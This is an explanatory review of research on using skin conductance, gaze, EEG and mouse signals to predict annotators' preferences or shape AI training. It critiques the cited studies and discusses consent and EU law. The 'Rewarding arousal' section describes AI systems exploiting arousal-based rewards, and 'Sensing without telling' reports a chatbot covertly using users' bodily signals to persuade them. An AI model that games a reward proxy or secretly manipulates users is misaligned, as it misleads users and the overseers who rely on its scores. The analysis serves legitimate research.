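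On this evidence, a bodily signal can show that someone remembers a choice, which could help a developer check whether an annotator read the answers properly. But a rule based on pupil size misjudged more than a third of individual trials, and pupil size didn't distinguish swaps that people reported from those they didn't. The signal also reflects what the person chose, which the developer already knows from the label.

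The percentages are unlikely to hold for AI answers. People can spot a photograph of the wrong scene at a glance, but two chatbot answers to the same question can share most of their content. Wu's annotators also worked online, so they couldn't complain to an experimenter in person.

Skin conductance might show the same surprise, because both it and pupil size respond to unexpected and significant events, but the procedure would need to change. Grassi's participants began to speak after five seconds. A skin conductance response may not peak until six seconds after an event, when talking would already be affecting the recording. Participants would have to look at the substitute silently for at least ten seconds. With text, they would also need to read far enough to recognise it, so the moment of surprise would vary. Showing a single distinctive sentence from each answer, rather than the whole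 answer, would make that moment easier to identify.

### Recordings with AI material

Researchers have begun to record skin conductance while people use AI-generated material. Lim, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *In Situ Analysis of Electrodermal Activity from Students*, asked 44 teenagers aged 13 to 16 to learn about sustainability in two eight-minute sessions. They questioned GPT-4o on a laptop in one session and read a printed text written by a person in the other. The finger sensors were home-made, and hardware faults left only 23 usable recordings.

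The researchers report larger skin conductance responses and a lower skin conductance level with the chatbot, which they interpret as more positive emotion and less mental effort. The p-values were 0.094 and 0.095, so both results count as significant only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.1 instead of the customary 0.05. They had also predicted that all five skin conductance measures would be higher with the chatbot, and tested whether the level was lower only after seeing that the data pointed that way.

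Choosing the direction of a test after looking at the data roughly doubles the risk of a false positive, from 10% to 20% here. If the five measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The measures come from the same recordings and overlap, so the true figure is lower. Still, two such results out of five are weak evidence of a difference. Even a real difference wouldn't show more positive emotion, because skin conductance responses follow arousal, not valence. Typing questions also involves more movement than reading a sheet of paper, even if the hand with the sensors stays still.

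Lim and colleagues didn't ask the students which way of learning they preferred. The students rated how pleasant, aroused and in control they felt, and the median ratings were identical for the chatbot and the text. Their median quiz score was four out of six after the chatbot and three after the text, but a quiz measures what someone learned, which can differ from what they enjoyed or would choose again.

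In the other recent example, *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people 14 short videos. One group heard film music by human composers, another heard AI music generated from detailed prompts, and the third heard AI music generated from simple prompts. The researchers measured skin resistance, so higher numbers mean less sweat.

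| Soundtrack | Average resistance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 345 kilohms | 449 kilohms |
| AI, detailed prompts | 439 kilohms | 381 kilohms |
| AI, simple prompts | 287 kilohms | 275 kilohms |

The researchers conclude that the music from detailed prompts was less arousing than the other two kinds. But the spread of values within each group is about as large as the group's average, and even larger in the human-made group. The researchers describe no correction for each person's resting level, and each group had different people, so the comparison partly measures differences in how dry their hands were.

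One person can noticeably change a group's average. A very dry palm with a conductance of 0.5 microsiemens has a resistance of 2,000 kilohms. If someone with that resistance replaced someone at 300 kilohms in a group of 29, the group's average would rise by about 59 kilohms, which is more than a third of the largest gap between the groups.

The differences are nonetheless highly significant in the published tests. The test values are so large that the researchers probably counted each of the roughly 1,200 viewings as a separate observation. If so, the tests greatly overstate how certain the result is, because 14 recordings from one person are not independent evidence about a soundtrack.

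Other measurements didn't match the skin data. Participants had wider pupils and gave higher arousal ratings with both kinds of AI music than with the human-made music, while pleasantness ratings hardly differed between the groups. Fišer and colleagues say they didn't ask about preference because each person heard only one type of soundtrack. They suggest that people may prefer human-made music because it felt more familiar, but they base this on earlier research about familiarity, not on their skin recordings.

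Neither study can show whether skin conductance predicts preference for AI material, because both compared average signals between conditions and neither included a choice to predict.

### Why long answers are hard to compare

A chatbot answer that takes 30 seconds to read is too long to treat as a single brief stimulus. For continuous tasks, *Discrete vs Continous Stimuli* recommends the skin conductance level or the rate of nonspecific responses, but these measures aren't well suited to a chatbot answer either, because it contains many brief events, such as a joke or an obvious mistake, with no rests between them.

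To treat the answer as a series of brief events, the developer has to work out which words caused a skin conductance response. Suppose a response begins 20 seconds after an annotator starts reading. If the delay is one to three seconds, the annotator read whatever caused it between 17 and 19 seconds. At four words a second, that is roughly words 68 to 76. But if this annotator reads 20% more slowly, it is words 54 to 61, which may well be in a different sentence. The annotator may also have gone back to an earlier line or been thinking about the other answer.

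Treating the answer as one continuous event avoids this problem but creates another, because the level changes slowly. If an irritating answer raises an annotator's level by 0.5 microsiemens, and the level then falls by 0.02 microsiemens a second, recovery takes 25 seconds. If the annotator goes straight on to a second answer and reads it for 30 seconds, their average level for that answer will be about 0.2 microsiemens too high.

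The computer records exactly when the annotator clicks on the preferred answer, but a skin conductance response around the click can't be assigned to either answer, because the annotator has read both by then. It might at most show how hard the decision was. The movement of clicking can also produce a response. In the card game, every draw requires the same movement, so its effect should mostly cancel when researchers compare decks, but a single click for a pair of answers allows no such comparison.

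If the annotator clicks as soon as the second answer ends, a skin conductance response related to the decision may overlap with the recording for the second answer. The second answer would then seem more arousing than the first for a reason unrelated to its content.

### A fair test of prediction

A better experiment would start with pairs of short answers, each about 60 words long and taking around 15 seconds to read. The computer would show the answers one at a time in random order, for the same length of time, with 15 seconds of blank screen after each. Participants would then have ten seconds to choose the better answer and say how strongly they preferred it. Each pair would take 70 seconds, so 30 pairs would take 35 minutes. The researchers would also record breathing and movement, and would decide how to score the skin conductance responses before collecting any data.

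The choice of pairs matters as much as the timing. If the worse answer in every pair is rude, people may well respond more to the answers they reject, and a program will learn that a large response means rejection. The test should also include pairs in which the better answer is more arousing. In this invented example, people respond more to the more arousing answer 70% of the time.

| Pairs | Larger response to | "Larger response means rejected" is right in |
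|---|---|---|
| 100 with a rude, worse answer | The rejected answer in 70 pairs | 70 pairs |
| 100 with an amusing, better answer | The chosen answer in 70 pairs | 30 pairs |
| All 200 | Each equally often | 100 pairs |

A study that used only the first type would report 70% accuracy, although the rule is no better than a coin toss across both types. Researchers should also test the rule on kinds of answers they didn't use to develop it. Otherwise, a program could learn which answers in the experiment were rude without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

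Skin conductance should then have to improve on information that costs less. For most pairs, the simplest prediction is that a participant will choose whatever most other people chose. Let M be the log-odds that other participants prefer answer A to answer B, and let R be the participant's response to A minus the response to B. The researchers could fit this model to some participants and test it on others:

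log-odds of choosing A = b₀ + b₁ × M + b₂ × R

They would compare the model's predictions with and without R. If R doesn't improve the predictions for new people, the sensor adds nothing beyond knowing what most people chose. In the study of condescending doctors, this comparison would have shown whether skin conductance could identify the students who disagreed with the majority.

A developer who only wants to check labels needs to know which choices people might change, so participants should also judge some of the same pairs again a week later, with their first choices hidden. This would test whether the first recording predicts which choices they change. The recording would also need to predict those changes better than participants' own ratings of how strong their preferences were, because people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed slight preferences more often than strong ones.

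The experiment would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% accuracy from guessing at the usual significance threshold. For 60% accuracy, it would need about 190. Twenty-six people who each judged 30 pairs would provide 780 comparisons, but one person's choices are not independent of one another, and neither are different people's judgements of the same pair, so the study would need considerably more people.

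The main result should also cover everyone who took part, including people with almost no skin conductance responses. If a method is right 60% of the time for the 28% of people who respond often enough, as in the study of doctors, and performs at chance for the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 50%, or about 53%.

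## Can bodily signals serve as feedback for training AI?

A bodily signal can be useful in training if it tracks something worth rewarding, even if it doesn't predict people's choices. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used human stress to teach a simulated car to drive. They measured stress from the pulse in a finger, not from skin conductance. Most researchers who have since tried bodily or behavioural signals on language models have also used signals other than skin conductance.

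### A car that learned from drivers' stress

When people are startled or anxious, less blood flows to their fingers, and the pulse wave there shrinks. McDuff and Kapoor recorded this pulse wave in four experienced drivers, who each steered the car through a maze for about 20 minutes. They then trained a neural network to predict the height of the wave from the view ahead of the car. The network could estimate how tense a driver would be in a new scene, so nobody had to wear a sensor while the car was being trained.

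The car's reward combined this estimate with a reward for the task, such as driving fast:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse height

A tall pulse wave indicates a calm driver, so the second term rewards scenes that people find safe. A crash ended the attempt and deducted ten points. In all three tasks (driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal), the car learned faster from a suitable mixture of the two rewards than from either alone. One likely reason is that drivers tensed up before a crash, so the car received a warning as it neared a wall as well as a penalty for hitting it. When the second term dominated, the car stayed safe but barely moved.

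A simpler reward based on the distance to the nearest wall didn't work as well, which suggests that the network had learned more than how to spot walls. But the network may not have predicted the pulse well. For the driver whose data McDuff and Kapoor used to train the car, its typical error was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for random guesses. If the random guesses were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing 0.5 would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly lower than the network's. The reward may have helped for reasons that had little to do with this driver's pulse, although McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other drivers.

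Driving also suits this method unusually well because tension behind the wheel usually means danger, so the designers knew that the car should avoid situations that caused it. A reader's tension is harder to interpret, since it can come from an answer that is wrong or from one that is right but unwelcome.

### Gaze, brain activity and the mouse

Three studies have tested whether bodily signals help a model predict which of two texts people prefer. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added eye-movement data to reward models. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded people's mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking.

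| Study | Signal | People recorded | Accuracy from text alone | Accuracy with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, OpenAssistant data | Simulated gaze | None | About 66% | 70–72% |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, HelpSteer2 data | Simulated gaze | None | 53–55% | 59–62% |
| Harada and Oseki | EEG | 12 | 79% | 82–83% |
| Chang and colleagues | Mouse and gaze | 59 | 55–56% | 61–64% |

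The gains are similar in size, but the studies measured quite different things. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used two existing programs to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word, without recording anyone, and gave these predictions to the reward model along with the text. The ranges in the table show results from the best setting for each of the three language models they tried.

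The programs computed the gaze data from the answers, so the data can't contain anything about what a particular annotator thought. They may still help a reward model identify which words readers dwell on. The version with gaze data also has slightly more adjustable parameters, which might account for part of the gain. On a separate benchmark, one model's accuracy rose from 41% to 61%, but the starting figure was below the 50% expected from random guessing. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a language model with the improved reward models.

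Harada and Oseki did train one. They used recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and paired the sentences afterwards. In each pair, they counted the more positive sentence as the preferred one. "Preference" in this study therefore means positive sentiment, so a reader who enjoyed a witty attack on a bad film more than a dull sentence of praise would still be counted as preferring the praise.

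The model that predicted these preferences used both the text and the EEG, and most of its accuracy came from the text. Replacing the EEG with random noise reduced accuracy to between 75% and 77%, so the recordings seemed to contain relevant information. Harada and Oseki then used the predicted preferences to train GPT-2-large, an old and fairly small language model, to write positive reviews. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred text in each pair without a separate reward model.

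With the same 506 pairs, the EEG-based preferences worked about as well as human ratings. Preferences predicted from the text alone also gave comparable results, so the extra accuracy from EEG made little difference to the final model. The reward captured only one quality, which can lead a model to contradict its prompt. When given the start of a sceptical sentence about whether anyone needs a certain 77-minute film, the trained model replied "Absolutely!" and began to praise it.

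The study by Chang and colleagues came closest to ordinary chatbot use. Online workers picked topics they wanted to learn about, asked chatbots questions and said which of two answers they preferred. Predictions from text alone were only slightly better than chance, probably because the answers came from capable models and rarely contained obvious errors. Mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64%, but the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on, which inflated the result. Without that selection step, accuracy was 61%, so the real gain is probably between five and nine percentage points.

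They then used the predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO, and had another AI model score the answers from 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.12 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 0.35 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 0.11 |
| Mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
| What the workers said they preferred | 0.11 |

Chang and colleagues used a different version of DPO for the stated preferences, because these came without a measure of confidence, so the last row of the table doesn't establish that watching people works better than asking them. The mouse results are more informative. Adding webcam gaze to the mouse data improved the predictions but made the trained models worse, perhaps because the gaze data were noisy. The mouse data were both the most useful signal and the cheapest, so a sensor that annotators have to attach to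 their hands has a demanding standard to meet.

Two further EEG studies are less encouraging. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) recorded four men, two for workload and two for agreement. To detect workload, they trained a program on periods of mental arithmetic and rest, then applied it during a ten-round spelling contest run by an AI. Estimated workload tended to rise over the rounds, but significantly so for only one of the two men. Because the words became harder with each round, tiredness or the passing of time could have produced the same trend.

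To detect agreement, the researchers trained an EEG program on reactions to a cursor that jumped towards or away from a target. It classified these jumps correctly 64% and 67% of the time for the two men. In conversation, its output fluctuated continuously and didn't clearly react to the words it was meant to detect, so they didn't test that part statistically. Someone therefore has to specify which moments matter for an event-based EEG program, just as for a skin conductance model.

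In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, 21 people compared pairs of answers from models that work with both images and text. The EEG recordings contained some information about their preferences, but combining EEG with existing reward models did not improve on the reward models alone.

### What these signals offer that skin conductance lacks

Gaze and mouse position show which part of an answer a person is reading. Chang and colleagues recorded both about ten times a second, down to the individual character. A skin conductance response comes too late to show which words caused it. EEG doesn't identify the words by itself either, but it is much faster. The agreement program used brain activity between 0.2 and 0.65 seconds after each jump. Researchers who know when someone read a word can therefore link it more closely to an EEG response than to a skin conductance response.

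These signals can also give some indication of whether a person likes or dislikes something. Chang and colleagues found that people tended to read further into the answers they preferred, though reading time is an imperfect measure of liking because people also slow down when a text confuses them. The agreement program was designed to distinguish moves a person would accept from moves they would not. Skin conductance, by contrast, rises with both pleasant and unpleasant excitement.

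Skin conductance might still be useful when combined with gaze tracking. Gaze could show which sentence a person had just read, and skin conductance could roughly indicate how strongly they reacted to it. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) describes suitable recordings from an eye-tracking study of AI answers that also measured skin conductance, focusing on brief changes in it. Nobody appears to have published a language model trained on skin conductance, though failed attempts or work inside companies might not have been made public.

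A developer who used skin conductance as feedback would also need a way to score new answers. Chang and colleagues' reward model needs mouse or gaze recordings as input, so people have to look at every answer it scores. McDuff and Kapoor avoided this by predicting the pulse from the scene. A developer could similarly train a model to predict skin conductance responses from text and use it to score millions of answers. But such a model would learn how people typically react to a text, and would lose any information the sensor had captured about one annotator's view of one answer.

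### Rewarding arousal

The most serious danger arises when the developer adds predicted arousal directly to the reward. Suppose answer A has a quality of 1.0 and an arousal of 0.1, while answer B has a quality of 0.7 and an arousal of 0.8. A is a sound answer to a medical question, say, and B is a more alarming and less accurate one. The developer gives arousal a weight of w:

reward = quality + w × arousal

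A then scores 1.0 + 0.1w and B scores 0.7 + 0.8w. B wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.3, so w must be above about 0.43.

A weight below 0.43 isn't harmless. RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the AI system close to how it behaved before this stage of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the formula for an ideally trained system, where β is the strength of the penalty:

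odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((reward for A − reward for B) / β)

If the system was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Weight on arousal | Reward for A | Reward for B | How often B appears instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 0.43 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 50% |
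| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 98% |

At a weight of 0.2, the worse answer appears more than three times as often as it would without the arousal term. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would miss this, because A, the better answer, still has the higher reward.

The problem is worse in real training, which considers far more than two answers. An AI system rewarded for arousal can discover alarming phrases, cliffhangers and insults that weren't in the original comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which training kept raising the score from an imperfect reward model even after a more trusted model's score had begun to fall. A developer watching only the first score would think the system was still improving.

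Giving arousal a negative weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one answer warns a user about a dangerous drug interaction (quality 1.0, arousal 0.8) and another leaves out the warning (quality 0.7, arousal 0.1). If the developer subtracts w × arousal from quality, the answer without the warning scores higher once w exceeds 0.43, the same threshold as before. The chatbot would learn to be soothing, much as the simulated car learned to stay still.

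A developer could choose the weight given to the sensor signal by testing which value produces the answers people judge best. That would catch the worst cases, but it relies on the human judgements the sensor was supposed to improve on. If those judgements are good enough to set the weight, they may be good enough to train the reward model without the sensor.

### Weighting labels and spotting strain

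A developer could instead keep arousal out of the reward and use the signal to decide how much to trust each label. One way is to multiply each label's penalty in reward-model training by a weight between 0 and 1:

penalty = weight × −ln(probability of the label)

If the annotator seemed tense and the developer gave the label a weight of 0.5, a surprising label's penalty of 3.05 would fall to about 1.5. Only the annotators' choices can raise an answer's score under this scheme, so an alarming answer gains nothing directly.

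Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for instance from reading disturbing material all day, may come to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. If many annotators shift in the same direction, averaging their labels will not remove the shift.

They illustrate this with a simple model. Let f be the share of labels that annotators give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability of preferring the more validating answer:

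overall preference = preference without strain + f × δ

If strain affects 20% of labels and raises that probability by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, this is a score difference of 0.12. With β at 0.1, as in the previous example, the trained system would give the validating answer 77% of the time instead of 50%. A small shift in the labels can therefore have a large effect on behaviour, at least if training works as the formula assumes.

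Labels from annotators who share working conditions are also less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent annotators. This makes a bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it.

All these values are illustrative, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't measure any annotators. They acknowledge that the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and that little is known about people who compare chatbot answers. Their planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, mainly to check whether their measures of sympathetic and validating language are reliable. Even a positive result wouldn't show that strained annotators caused any difference between the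 versions.

Where nobody has recorded an annotator's state, they suggest using working time, gaps between judgements and the recent share of disturbing prompts as rough substitutes. They don't propose sensors or reduced weights. Developers often have this information already. To be useful, a skin conductance sensor would have to detect strain that these records miss, which is doubtful because skin conductance tracked reported anxiety only weakly in the experiments by Beaurenaut and colleagues.

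Reduced weights can also introduce bias. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to a message about self-harm. Forty show signs of arousal, and 80% of them prefer the warmer answer, compared with 50% of the other 60.

| Treatment of the 40 aroused annotators | Overall preference for the warmer answer |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 62% |
| Half weight | 57.5% |
| Excluded | 50% |

The 40 may have been exhausted and wanted comfort themselves, or they may have read the message more attentively and better understood what the person needed. The developer couldn't tell from skin conductance which explanation was right, and so wouldn't know which group to believe when choosing between the two answers.

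Developers would do better to test first whether strain changes people's choices. They could randomly assign some pairs to the start of a shift and others to the end, after annotators have read either ordinary or disturbing material. If preferences change only after the disturbing material, developers have evidence of a problem and could respond with shorter shifts or more varied work. The experiment needs no sensors, but it would need ethical review because it deliberately exposes people to distressing content.

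A flag for strain is easier to defend when it leads to a break than when it reduces the weight given to the annotator's ratings. If the signal is wrong, the annotator gets an unnecessary rest, whereas reducing the weight silently discards part of their judgement. The benefit to annotators would still depend on the employer, since a manager could use the same flag to decide whose contract not to renew.

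### Sensing without telling

Bodily signals can also influence a chatbot after training, while someone is using it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo information about people's heart rate and pupil size while it tried to change their minds. Twenty-four participants each had four spoken conversations in a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors. They chose everyday topics on which they had clear views, such as AI in education, and the chatbot argued the other side.

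In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with their resting averages. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the measurements nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only after their second conversation.

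Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across the whole study, people shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). After Wei and colleagues told them about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. But the informed conversations always came second, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the chatbot could explain some of that change.

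The study doesn't show that the chatbot read people's emotions correctly, or even that the signals made it more persuasive. In the sensing conversations, the chatbot also received extra instructions to adapt, which may have changed its style regardless of the measurements. It asked questions in 68% of its replies with sensing, compared with 92% without, and the conversations were slightly shorter. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, but in only 15% when it had instructions alone. That test shows that the signals affected the wording, but not that they had to be accurate.

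A better control would keep the chatbot's instructions the same but feed it another person's heart rate and pupil data. If the chatbot remained just as persuasive, the content of the signals would not matter much. Users would still have good reason to object, because the system secretly used their bodily signals to try to change their minds.

People who are told about a sensor may still be unable to judge its influence. One participant, after learning about the sensing, said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues recommend an indicator that stays visible while a chatbot has access to bodily data, a record of when it used the data, and a way to turn the feature off without losing the service. Turning it off should remove both the signals and the instructions to adapt to them.

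### Consent and the law

Wei and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee, limited the concealment to two conversations and explained the study afterwards. Annotators, however, may depend on the work, and agreeing to wear a sensor isn't much of a choice if refusing means losing the job. Meaningful consent would require offering equally paid work to people who decline and specifying what the developer may do with the recordings. An annotator might accept a sensor that schedules breaks but object to one that secretly reduces the weight of their labels.

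A skin conductance recording can also reveal more than an annotator meant to share. Some medicines nearly abolish the response, so a flat recording might hint at a medical condition. Electrodes on the palm are inconvenient, but they make it hard to record someone without their knowledge. By contrast, McDuff and Kapoor note that cameras can measure the pulse without touching the person, and Chang and colleagues warn that their own results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

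In the European Union, consent may not be enough to permit using bodily signals as feedback, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The Act's introductory text counts satisfaction, amusement and anger as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue.

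A system that used skin conductance to infer whether an annotator was satisfied with an answer would therefore probably break the law. A developer might argue that the system infers a preference, not an emotion. This argument is more convincing for a program that only predicts clicks than for one that first estimates excitement or annoyance. It would be awkward to make about skin conductance, which people usually record because it reflects arousal.

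Detecting tiredness seems to fall outside the ban, but distress is harder to classify. The exception for medical or safety reasons might cover a system meant to protect annotators from harmful material, but a developer could hardly rely on it to use the same system mainly for cleaning up training data.

The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a university could probably still test whether skin conductance predicts preferences, subject to data protection law and ethical review. A company that used the method on its paid annotators would have a much weaker claim to that exemption. Many annotators also work outside the EU, in countries such as Kenya, and it is less clear how far the ban protects them when a company sells the resulting chatbot in Europe.
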